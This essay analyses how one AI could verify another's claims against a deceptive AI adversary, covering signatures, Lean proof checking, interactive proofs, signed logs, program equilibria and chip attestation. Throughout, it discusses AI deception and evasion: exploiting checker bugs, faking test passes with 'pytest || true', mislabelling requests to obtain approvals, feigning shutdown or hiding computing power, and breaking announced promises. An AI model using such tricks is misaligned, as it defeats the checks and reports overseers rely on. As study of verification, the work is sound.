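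Suppose C has a perfectly efficient computer and erases only one bit for each key it tries. Trying every 256-bit key would take about 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules, about as much energy as 25 billion stars like the Sun give off over their lifetimes. Testing a key takes thousands of steps, so the real figure would be far higher.

Shorter keys are much less safe. On the same assumptions, trying every 128-bit key takes about 9 × 10¹⁵ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in under four months. Even if each test took ten thousand times as much energy, a civilization that used all the power on a planet could try them all. This search does not threaten the message tag at 128 bits, because C cannot recognise the right key when it reaches it. With a signature, C can check each guess against the public key, so the secret has to be long enough to make the search infeasible.

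The energy limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer could in principle largely avoid it by working almost entirely with reversible steps, although it would still need time and machinery. A quantum computer could also search *N* keys in about √*N* steps, or about 2¹²⁸ steps for 256-bit keys. A can make up for this by doubling the length of its keys. With 512-bit keys, an ordinary search that erased one bit per key would take more than 10⁶⁰ times the energy in all the ordinary matter in the observable universe.

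So if C could only search exhaustively, A could keep the search out of reach with little extra computation. But C's main advantage is that it knows more mathematics, and the energy argument doesn't apply if C finds a shortcut. B can be confident that C will not try every key, but it has much weaker grounds for thinking that C will not find a faster method.

### The authenticated liar

Even if nobody ever finds a shortcut for forging signatures, B would know only that someone used A's private key to sign exactly this message, not that A is free, truthful or sincere.

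A may not notice if C copies its private key. If A does notice, it can announce that the key is no longer good, but if C controls the channel, it can stop the announcement from reaching B. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips to erase their keys when they detect tampering, which helps against physical theft but not if C talks A into signing.

A can also split the power to sign among several parties, so that every signature requires a chosen number of them. *Threshold Signatures from One-Way Functions* (Branco and Malavolta, 2025) shows how to do this for any number of parties, assuming only that one-way functions exist. For instance, A could run five sites and require three of them for every signature. If C had a 10% chance of capturing each site, independently of the others, its chance of capturing at least three would be under 1%. But if all five ran the same software, a single flaw could let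 C capture them all at once, and the chance would go back to 10%.

Even if A is free, it may lie. A receiver that checked only the sender's signature accepted 643 of the 712 false messages in Ghosh's test set, or about 90%. In nearly all the protocols in the test, the sender signs with its own key or its platform's, so it can sign a lie. The exceptions include some receipts and payment mandates that carry a signature the sender could not have made. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for keeping signed records of AI decisions, has the same limitation, because whoever holds a key can correctly sign a false report.

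B might ask other AIs to confirm what A says, and check their signatures too. This helps if they are honest and have separate sources of information, but *AIREP* warns that witnesses may collude or sign conflicting versions of a record for different audiences. A could also sign conflicting messages itself, such as "I will disarm" for B and "I will not disarm" for someone else. Both signatures would be valid, and B would discover the conflict only by comparing messages with the other receiver over a channel that C could not control.

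*The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) examines systems that accept a claim once enough AI validators have signed an endorsement. Validators that follow every rule may still make the same mistakes if they share training data, tools or an underlying model. Endorsements from five copies of one model may then be worth little more than one, although the signatures look just like those of five independent validators.

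For an offer to disarm, A's sincerity matters most, and a signature affects it only indirectly. If A signs the offer and then breaks its word, B can show the signed promise to other AIs, which it could not usefully do with a message tag. That gives A a reason to keep the promise if it wants others to trust it later. But A could claim that someone had stolen its key. And if A expects that disarming B will leave it with no rivals, it may willingly accept a damaged reputation.

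## The view that an AI can check the claim instead of the sender

Some claims come with evidence that B can test without trusting anyone who handled it. Suppose B reads in a message that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97. B can multiply the numbers itself, and the answer is the same whether the message came from A, from C or from someone who stole A's key. On this view, B should ask for such evidence wherever it can and worry much less about signatures.

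This is possible because a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. The prover makes a claim and offers evidence for it, and the verifier checks the evidence. The verifier can be far weaker than the prover and distrust it completely. If a false claim can never have a valid proof, then a valid proof shows that the claim is true, however likely B thought the prover was to lie. A more intelligent prover can even help B by finding proofs of true claims that B would never have found.

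### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, mathematicians were in roughly B's position. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) reports that he thinks a printed version would be far too long for any human to check. He also did not fully understand some of the mathematics in it, according to a Japanese news report, Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

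The search took about six weeks. Once the proof was in its most elementary form, the checking program nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A large part of Lean translates the author's shorthand into elementary steps, and a much smaller part, the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Nobody has to trust the large part, because the kernel should reject any invalid step that part produces. The check doesn't depend on why a step is useful or where the argument is going.

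A file can pass the kernel and still not prove what its author announces. The author might have stated the theorem wrongly, or slipped the conclusion in as an extra assumption. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers ruled out the first possibility. Alpöge had used a statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Loeffler and Stoll had described that statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof existed. The volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

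Andrew Sutherland of MIT dealt with the second possibility in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), finding that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. The volunteers also ran their checkers on a bare export of the logical steps, so that malicious code in the original files could not affect them. B should take the same precaution, because a "proof" from C could be an attack on the machine that opens it.

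### What B still has to trust

B must first be sure that the formal statement means what B thinks it means. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Lean confirms the logic, but mathematicians disagree about whether the theorem answers the original question, as Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* (2026) reports. C could exploit this kind of mismatch. It might offer B a proof that some monitoring program never gives a false report on A's weapons, with "false" defined as "different from what the sensor showed". The theorem would be correct, but it would not protect B against a doctored sensor. B would be safer writing the statement itself, as long as it can express exactly what it wants to know.

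Checkers can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the disproof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains why in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). The kernel failed to inspect certain parts of a definition. Nanoda did inspect them, but an unrelated bug let through an expression that the disproof had put there.

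C would look for this kind of failure, so a second checker protects B less well against C than against accidental errors. Lawrence Paulson, who created a rival system, doubts that second checkers help much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a system's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes were found through a deliberate search, not in a proof that someone had put forward, but they show that a second checker makes C's task harder.

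The security company Trail of Bits found a fault outside Lean's kernel that made the program show a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) lists the affected versions, including 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. Lean's own tick marks were therefore weak evidence, and the separate checkers mattered a good deal.

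Con-leche is a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, which is meant to rule out such bugs. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, supervised by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in checkers, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. He had not seen any AI do this unless asked to.

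According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the proof about con-leche also relies on the official kernel, which checked it, and on the assumption that set theory contains no contradictions. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have bugs, so Breitner used AI to produce a second version in another programming language.

Claude helped find the Riemann proof and wrote a checker that accepted it, and Sutherland used Claude to run his checks. If Claude had been C, those results alone would have been poor evidence. But mathematicians also had the official kernel, checkers written by other people, and dozens of volunteers who compiled the proof and got the same export file. B may have only one computer, and if C built it, C can make it report that any proof is valid.

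### Questioning the prover

Some true claims have no known short proof. B can still check many of them by asking questions that the prover could answer reliably only if the claim were true. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced these "interactive proofs" in the 1980s. B can check more claims this way, but must accept a tiny chance of error.

The classic example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are the same if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. To prove that two graphs are the same, a prover only has to show B the relabelling. To prove that they differ, it seems to need to rule out every relabelling, and for graphs with 50 points there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way around this:

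1. B secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. B shuffles the labels on its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph B chose.
4. They repeat this with a new coin toss and a new shuffle each time.

If the graphs differ, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover can always tell which. If they are the same, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so it contains no information about the coin and the prover can only guess. A cheating prover therefore passes each round with probability 1/2, and 40 rounds with probability 1/2⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion. As with the message tag, greater intelligence doesn't improve its chances.

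This protection fails if C can see B's memory or predict its random numbers, because C would then answer correctly in all 40 rounds and B would become almost certain of something false. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later showed that any interactive proof can be redesigned so that the verifier announces each random choice as soon as it makes it. C would then gain nothing by reading B's memory of past choices, but it could still deceive B if it could predict or control the next one.

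Interactive proofs work for far more than graph problems. In 1990, Adi Shamir completed a proof that IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of problems whose answers a verifier can check by questioning a prover in a reasonable time. PSPACE is the set a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Reasonable" means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) For instance, C could convince B that the first player in a complicated board game can force a win within 300 moves, without giving a reply to every possible line of play, as an ordinary proof might have to.

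The main technique is to turn the claim into one about an enormous sum, then check the total without adding it up. Let *f*(*x*, *y*) = 3*xy* + *x* + 2. Its four values when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1 add up to 2 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 13. Suppose the prover says 15:

- B asks for a formula for *f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1). The true formula is 5*x* + 4, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 13, so the prover has to lie again. It might send 7*x* + 4, whose values are 4 and 11.
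- B picks a random number *r* from 0 to 100, with all arithmetic modulo 101, and asks the prover to justify its formula at *x* = *r*. The true and false formulas agree only at 0, so with probability 100/101 the prover now has another false claim to defend, about a sum with only *y* left in it.
- B repeats the step for *y*, then calculates a single value of *f* for itself and compares.

With 200 variables, the sum would have more than 10⁶⁰ terms, but B would need only 200 rounds. If B also replaced 101 with a prime of about 2¹²⁸, a lie would have a negligible chance of passing every round. The theorem makes B's part easy, but the prover still has to compute the answer, and for a large enough game even C may be unable to do so.

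B can check still more by questioning two provers who cannot communicate, as a detective might question two suspects in separate rooms. A single prover can adapt each answer to the questions it has already heard, but two separated provers don't know what B is asking the other, even if they agreed on a story beforehand. B can ask one about a group of details and the other about a single detail from that group, and compare the answers. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund showed that this lets B check claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long, too long for B to read.

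B can prevent the provers from consulting each other by keeping them far apart. Light takes about a second to travel 300,000 kilometres, so provers separated by that distance cannot communicate in time if B demands both answers within half a second. But B needs equipment it trusts beside each prover, or C could give both answers from one place. Provers that share entangled quantum particles can also cheat in some of these protocols without exchanging any signal, so B would need a protocol that is secure against entangled provers.

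### Evidence that something happened

All of these methods check mathematical claims, but B mostly wants to know about events. Ghosh's Proof-Carrying Message protocol applies the same idea to records of what an agent did. In its test, it accepted only ten of the 712 false messages. The protocol assumes that an adversary completely controls the sending agent and can make it write anything, choose which evidence to show and replay old messages. But it depends on a trusted "signer", a separate service that holds all the keys and keeps a log that the agent cannot write to.

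Suppose A wants to tell B that some software passed its tests. A program outside A's control runs the tests and reports the result to the signer, which adds it to the log. A attaches the record to its message, along with a short proof that the log contains it. The proof is short because the log combines its records in pairs into digests, then keeps combining the digests in pairs until one remains, which the signer signs. In a log of a million records, 20 digests are enough to connect any record to the signed digest. B can check the proof and the signature in about a millisecond without contacting the signer.

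The protocol marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never marks a claim as proven if it rests only on A's own report. Of the 712 false messages, it rejected 626, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. It proved 76 of the 78 honest claims that had suitable evidence. It missed two of the four targets Ghosh had set in advance: accepting no false messages and proving at least 99% of such honest claims. A modelled receiver that applied three existing protocols together accepted 365 of the false messages, or 51%.

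Much of the difficulty was deciding what a record proves. The command "pytest || true" runs a set of tests but reports success even if they fail. An agent could also give the name "refund-81-approved" to a harmless request to read a file, get a person to approve the request, and then cite the approval as evidence for the refund. An earlier version of the protocol accepted approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one. As with a badly stated theorem, the evidence is genuine but supports a different claim from the one the receiver has in mind.

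B has to trust the signer instead of A. This is often an improvement, because the signer has a narrow job and can run on a separate machine. But anyone who steals the signer's key can sign false messages and invent records to support them. Outside witnesses can make invented records easier to expose, but they do not countersign the messages. If C could capture A, B should consider whether C could also capture the signer.

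### Claims that have no proof

Even if the signer is honest, a log could show that A dismantled the weapons at four sites, but not that they are still dismantled or that there is no fifth site. Ghosh accepts both limits. A record shows only that something once happened, and the sender chooses which records to disclose.

C can mislead B with true claims by choosing which ones to send. If A has kept 10 of its 20 promises, C can send B proof of each of the 10, and every proof will pass. The same proofs would be available if A had kept all 20, so B learns little from them about whether A kept the rest. B has to consider what C might have left out.

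B can sometimes learn from A's silence, by an argument that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed in 1981. Suppose B knows that A can prove how many of its four sites it has dismantled, and that A wants the number to look high. If A has dismantled all four, it will prove so. B can therefore assume that a silent A has dismantled at most three, so an A that has dismantled three also has a reason to prove it. The same reasoning applies to two and to one, so B can conclude that a silent A has dismantled none. But the argument fails if A may have lost its records or C may have blocked the message, and it doesn't help with a site that B has never heard of.

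Suppose A tells B, "I will disarm if you do." B most needs to know what A will do after B has disarmed. A can prove that it is able to disarm, or that it has kept earlier promises, but it cannot produce a record of a future decision. A's present intentions are no easier to prove, because they leave no record outside A unless A acts on them. If A is a program, the closest it could come to proving its promise would be to prove something about the code that will make the decision.

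## The view that AIs can verify each other's code

If A is a program, its code and inputs determine what it will do after B disarms. If B could read that code, it could work out whether A would disarm in return, regardless of who sent the offer, and would have little need for A's promises. According to *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), players who can inspect each other's code can make credible commitments that are impossible in ordinary games.

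B cannot verify every program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop, and the same is true of most other questions about what programs do. But an honest A wants B to understand it, so A can choose code that is easy to analyse. B can refuse to disarm with any AI whose code it can't follow.

### A program that cooperates with its own copy

Suppose A and B each get 2 if both disarm and 0 if neither does. If only one disarms, it gets −1 and the other gets 3. Whatever A does, B does better by keeping its weapons (3 instead of 2 if A disarms, 0 instead of −1 if A doesn't), and the same is true for A. So both keep their weapons and get 0, although both would get 2 if they disarmed. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

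*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how two players can both disarm if they act through programs. Each player submits a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses. One program compares the two texts, disarms if they are identical, and otherwise keeps its weapons. If A and B both submit this program, both disarm. If A submits anything else, the texts differ, B keeps its weapons, and A gets at most 0 instead of 2. The same is true for B, so neither can gain by switching and the two programs form an equilibrium.

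Tennenholtz also proved that programs like this can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others did their worst. That minimum is 0 for both A and B, so readable code would let them enforce more than one agreement, and they would still have to choose between them. They could even settle on a lopsided deal in which B always disarms and A disarms half the time, which gives A an average of 2.5 and B only 0.5.

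The exact-copy program is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that it does not cooperate with a version of itself that differs only in a comment, a note to human readers that has no effect on what the program does. The code of two AIs from different developers would never match exactly, so they could not use this method to cooperate.

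*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies programs that simulate each other instead of comparing source code, so that two programs that act alike get the same treatment. These simulations could continue forever, with A simulating B simulating A. Oesterheld had earlier avoided this with a program that cooperates without running a simulation in a small random share of cases and otherwise copies what its simulated opponent does. If the share is 1%, the chain ends after about a hundred levels on average.

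### Cooperating because of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) showed that programs with different code can cooperate by proving things about each other. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length. In B's position, one of these programs would disarm if it found a proof that A will disarm, and would otherwise keep its weapons. Nobody can exploit this program as long as its logic never proves anything false, because it then disarms only if A will.

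When two such programs meet, each searches for a proof that the other will disarm, and both searches succeed if the limit on proof length is large enough. They might seem bound to get stuck, because each program will disarm only if it finds its proof. When Critch and his co-authors asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% expected the searches to fail.

The explanation is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system of logic can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X. For most unproven claims, the system cannot prove that "if" statement. Here it can, because a proof that both AIs will disarm would cause them to disarm. The argument relies on a sentence, S, that refers to itself: "If there is a proof of S, then A and B will both disarm."

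1. Suppose there is a proof of S. Checking a proof is mechanical, so there is also a proof that S has a proof. Together, these give a proof that A and B will both disarm.
2. If there is a proof that both will disarm, A and B can find it, and their code then makes them disarm.
3. So if there is a proof of S, both will disarm. But that is exactly the statement S, so the first two steps have proved S.
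4. Since S now has a proof, A and B will both disarm.

Every step of the reasoning is valid, although it looks circular, and A and B can each find it. They don't need the same code or even the same programming language. The result also holds when the programs act with some randomness. If each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least *q*, and cooperates with probability *q* if it finds one, both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 98% when *q* is 99%.

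The search could take far too long because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. But Critch and colleagues point out that the search would end in a fraction of a second if the right proof came first. A could therefore send the proof with its offer, and B would only have to check it.

The outcome depends heavily on what an AI does when it finds no proof. Critch and colleagues also considered programs that cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect. When two of these programs meet, both defect, because the same argument makes defection self-fulfilling, even though the programs seem more generous. If B were such a program and A disarmed only if it found a proof that B would, B would disarm alone. Critch and colleagues conjectured this last result but did not prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux,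 Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves it for a specific system of logic, with the proof checked in Lean.

### Is the code on display the code that runs?

All these results assume that B sees A's real code. Tennenholtz's setting guarantees this, because the shared computer runs the same text that the other program reads. An AI that receives code in a message has no such guarantee. C could send B a copy of B's own program under A's name while running something else. Even if A sends its real code, it might replace that code later.

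Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can make its program do anything it likes without changing what the other observes, any equilibrium in which the players choose their programs without randomizing leads only to an outcome of the ordinary game. For A and B, that means both keep their weapons. B could test A's behaviour instead of reading its code, but if A can tell a test from the real decision, it can pass every test and still betray B.

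B may have only partial evidence about A's code. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, each of which received a signal that removed part of its uncertainty about its opponent. Some would cooperate only if they were at least 80% sure that their opponent was a program they were meant to cooperate with. In one version of the experiment, these programs never all cooperated when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty, but always did when it removed 48%. Programs that needed to be only 50% sure required a signal that removed 14%. Programs that required certainty cooperated only with complete transparency.

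The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs and signals, but they suggest that an AI that demands certainty may miss out on cooperation that a slightly less demanding one could achieve.

### Building a successor together

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, proposed a way for AIs to avoid relying on code that one of them merely displays. The idea builds on a suggestion by Tim Freeman that an AI could prove what code it runs by rebuilding itself from scratch while the other watches. In what Dai called "secure joint construction", the two AIs build a single successor instead:

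1. A and B bargain until they agree on a design.
2. They build the new machine together, and each monitors the work to make sure that it follows the design.
3. Each transfers its weapons, computers and other resources to the new machine.
4. A and B shut down.

Neither AI then has to rely on the other's promise to disarm, because one machine controls both arsenals. Dai conjectured that this method would let AIs achieve exactly the same cooperation as knowing each other's code. The proposal assumes that the necessary technology is available.

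Other participants asked which AI would transfer its resources first, since the other might then keep its own. Dai proposed programming the successor so that, if only A's resources arrive, it acts exactly as A would have. A then loses nothing by going first. Dai accepted that A and B would still have to bargain over the successor's design. The scheme is meant to replace the courts that enforce agreements.

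The scheme also requires both AIs to watch the same building site, which may be impractical if they are light-years apart. Some of their powers may be impossible to hand over, such as permissions that a third party has granted to only one of them. In a later discussion, a sceptic added that an AI could pretend to shut down, or secretly build a second successor that served only its own goals. A defender of the scheme replied that the joint successor would outcompete whatever remained of the originals, but that depends on how much the cheating AI has kept back.

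This is a serious problem if B's partner is C, or an A that is much more capable than B. Suppose B and its partner each transfer 100 units of computing power, but the partner has another 300 that B doesn't know about. The successor then starts with 200 units and faces a rival with 300. B can watch the declared computers work, but that doesn't rule out others, just as a log can't rule out a fifth weapons site.

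One proposed remedy is for B to give its partner puzzles hard enough to use up all the partner's spare capacity, leaving none for secret work. But B would have to know the partner's total capacity, and a cleverer partner might solve the puzzles faster, using a method B hasn't thought of.

A stronger partner could also hide a flaw in the design. B could write the design itself, but that would not fully protect B, since C might accept the design because it has noticed a flaw that B missed.

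Inspection sometimes works even when the opponent is more intelligent. Airport guards don't have to outwit every smuggler if they can make smuggling harder than travelling without contraband. But the guards know roughly what a weapon looks like, while B may have no idea what to look for in a machine that C helped to design. B would be safest with a successor simple enough to verify completely, though such a machine might not be able to take over the work of two advanced AIs.

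### Can anyone prove things about a neural network?

The programs in Critch and colleagues' examples are only a few lines long. Today's most capable AIs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and an inspector can learn very little by reading those numbers. For this reason, Marcellino doubted in a short post on the forum LessWrong that superintelligences could feasibly prove things about each other's code. Someone replied that AIs may no longer be neural networks by the time they are superintelligent.

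That may be right, but it doesn't help B if A is a neural network now. Duclaux and colleagues accept that their toy programs are far from such networks, and hope that research into how networks work internally will help close the gap. A more basic difficulty is that cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a capable builder can hide behaviour in a network where a weaker inspector cannot find it.

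Two identical networks could still use Tennenholtz's method, since comparing files doesn't require understanding them. But every number in the networks would have to match, along with any instructions and memories that affect the decision. A could also hand control of its weapons to a short, separate program that it cannot override. B could then prove what that program will do, but it would still have to find out whether A can control the weapons another way.

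### Reports from chips

Some chips can already report which program they are running, a process called attestation. The manufacturer gives the chip a private key, and the chip runs programs in a protected area that even the computer's operator should not be able to read or alter. When a program loads, the chip computes a digest of it. It then signs a report containing the digest and a fresh number from B. B checks the signature and compares the digest with that of the code it has inspected. As Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains, the report certifies that the chip ran the code the customer wanted.

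AI companies can use these reports to protect their models. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which a separate service releases the key that decrypts a model only after the machine has proved that its software is intact. NVIDIA notes that this doesn't protect against vulnerabilities in the application itself. B would have even more left to verify. Even if a chip correctly reported that it was running a particular neural network, B still wouldn't know how that network would decide, or whether A was running a different one elsewhere.

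The report may not come from the machine B is talking to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection. None stopped an attacker from getting a customer to verify a genuine machine and then send its data to a different one.

Attackers with physical access can even forge attestation reports. Researchers disclosed one such attack in October 2025. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report had nonsensical contents and still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) again forged reports on Intel's technology, using a small, cheap device.

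The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the 2025 attack outside research. It also reported that AMD planned no fix, because the company does not count physical attacks among the threats its technology should withstand. Intel (2025) took the same position on such attacks.

This exclusion matters to B because the AI that wants to convince it may own the chip. A, or a C that has captured A, could open the machine at any time. Attestation therefore gives B some protection against a remote attacker but much less against the machine's owner. Even a remote attacker may succeed, since *Mior* (2026) describes forging attestation reports on AMD chips with software alone.

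*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that fixing the weakness behind the 2025 attack requires changing the hardware, and that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack in the meantime. To rely on that protection, B would have to trust the guards.

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers current chips probably good enough for checking commercial AI, but warns against relying on them if the United States or China tried hard to break them. Harack suggests that rivals could jointly oversee a secure data centre. Each side would compute in private and record digests that commit it to the data it used. It could later show in the shared centre that the data match the digests and that the computing followed the agreed rules, without revealing its secrets to the other side.

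This resembles Dai's scheme, except that the two sides build an inspector together and continue to exist separately. That would be easier for them to accept, but it has the same weakness if one side is much better at hiding flaws in the inspector.

### Proving what an agent did

Chips are only one way to show which program produced a message. Whoever hosts an AI agent can swap its model, alter what it reads and writes, or invent messages in its name. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Verifiable Execution Traces (VET) that would let others detect this.

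Each agent has an identity document that lists its model and tools, together with a way to check the output of each. The agent's identifier is a digest of the document, so the host cannot change the list without changing the identifier. A message comes with proofs for the steps that led to it, and the receiver checks that every proof is valid and that the steps fit together. Grigor and colleagues compare several kinds of proof:

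| Kind of proof | What the receiver has to trust | Approximate cost compared with no proof |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof of the computation | The cryptography | 100 to 10,000 times |
| Report from a protected chip | The chip and its manufacturer | 1 to 1.3 times |
| Notarised record of a web connection | The notary and the service at the other end | 2 to 5 times |
| Repetition by a committee | An honest majority of its members | One full run per member |

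Cryptographic proofs, which developed from interactive proofs, would suit B best because they need no trusted hardware. But Grigor and colleagues found that these proofs worked only for small and medium-sized networks, about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For agents that use a large model over the internet, they favour the notarised record. A notary takes part in the encrypted connection to the model's provider and signs a record of the exchange without being able to read it. They used this method to build a trading agent that supplies proofs for each decision.

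VET assumes that the host may be malicious but has limited computing power and cannot break standard cryptography. It also assumes that the model's provider and other outside services behave correctly and do not collude with the host. Both assumptions may fail if C hosts A. C may be able to break the cryptography because it knows more mathematics than the designers did, and it may have taken control of the provider.

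Even if both assumptions hold, C can choose which of A's messages to pass on. Suppose A is undecided and would offer to disarm in only 5% of runs. If C runs A 100 times, it has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one offer, which it can send to B with a valid proof. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that VET doesn't yet prevent a host from influencing an agent by suppressing its messages.

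## The view that good odds are enough

Every method so far leaves some chance that B is wrong about A. On this view, B can accept that, because it has to decide what to do and it can often decide well without being certain.

Suppose A invites B to join a project. If B joins, it gains 10 if the invitation is sincere and loses 20 if it is a trick. If B stands aside, it gains 4 either way. If *p* is B's confidence that the invitation is sincere, B gains 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) on average by joining. This is more than 4 when *p* is above 0.8, so B should join if it puts the odds of sincerity at better than four to one.

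If B starts at even odds, the message has to multiply them by more than four. Assuming that a sincere A would always send the message, Bayes' rule implies that it does so only if *d*, the chance that a deceiver would send it, is below 1/4. If B initially thinks that only one such sender in ten is sincere, *d* has to be below 1/36.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If B would lose 20,000 to a trick instead of 20, it should join only if it is more than 99.97% confident. B may have no way to become that confident. If it starts from even odds, a 1% chance that a deceiving C has captured A is enough to hold its confidence at about 99%. When B could lose everything it has, this view recommends almost as much caution as a demand for certainty. But if standing aside is also terrible, say because it leads to a war in which B loses 15, B should join at any confidence above one in six. C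 could exploit this by making standing aside look worse than it is.

A harder problem is that the odds depend on who receives the offer. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a used car that costs $8,000 and is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should again want to be more than 80% sure that it works before paying. But if the salesmen are cleverer than the buyer, they can tell whether he knows anything about cars, and they bring out the broken ones if he doesn't. He would then be wrong to rely on the share of all cars that work. B should likewise ask how often such offers are sincere when they are made to an AI as easy to fool as B.

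### Why A's word is weak evidence

The easiest way for A to raise B's confidence is to talk. Economists call messages "cheap talk" if they cost nothing to send and bind nobody. In *Lecture 4*, from a 2024 course at MIT, Wolitzky explains that cheap talk always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's words have no connection with the facts and the receiver ignores them. This is the only possible outcome in some cases, such as a yes-or-no decision where the sender wants a yes whatever the facts are. B's decision about the project is like this, since a sincere A and a scheming C both want B to join and will say whatever makes that more likely.

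C would do better if it could restrain itself. If it sent the invitation on just under a quarter of the occasions when it wanted to trick B, B would have good reason to accept every invitation, and every trick would work. But once B accepts them all, C gains by sending more, so *d* rises to 1. B then faces even odds again and stands aside. For B to have good reason to accept, something other than C's good intentions has to keep *d* below 0.25.

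Talk is more useful when the two sides want similar things. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed the cases between full agreement and full conflict. Suppose A has measured how dangerous C is on a scale from 0 to 1, and B initially considers every level equally likely. B wants the share of its resources it spends on defence to equal C's danger level. A benefits from B's defences, so it wants that share to be 0.12 higher. If B took A's figures at face value, A would exaggerate.

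A can still credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.26. B will then assume the danger is in the middle of that range and spend 0.13 or 0.63. If the danger is exactly 0.26, A wants B to spend 0.38, which is equally far from both. A prefers 0.13 when the danger is lower and 0.63 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie. If A wanted B to spend only 0.01 more than the danger level, it could credibly say which of seven ranges the danger falls in. If A wanted B to spend 0.25 more, B could learn nothing from A's message.

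This is the limit for a single message. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) proves that long conversations can sometimes achieve more, even if only one side has private information. B may therefore learn more by replying to A than by studying A's first message.

Today's language models are more candid than the theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. The models mostly reported the true value plus their own bias, so a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it. However, when the researchers told them how many ranges the theory predicts, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model. The reasoning models could play strategically but didn't unprompted, and B has no reason to expect C to show the same restraint.

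Models are less reliable about promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six games in which each player publicly announces a move and then privately chooses one. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios on average. The researchers assigned the announcements, and a model might more often keep a promise it made itself. Still, a promise the sender can break without penalty looks like poor evidence for an AI that needs to be 80% sure.

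### Signals that cost something

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one extreme and evidence that a sender can withhold but not falsify as the other. Messages that a deceiver could send, but only at some loss to itself, fall between the two.

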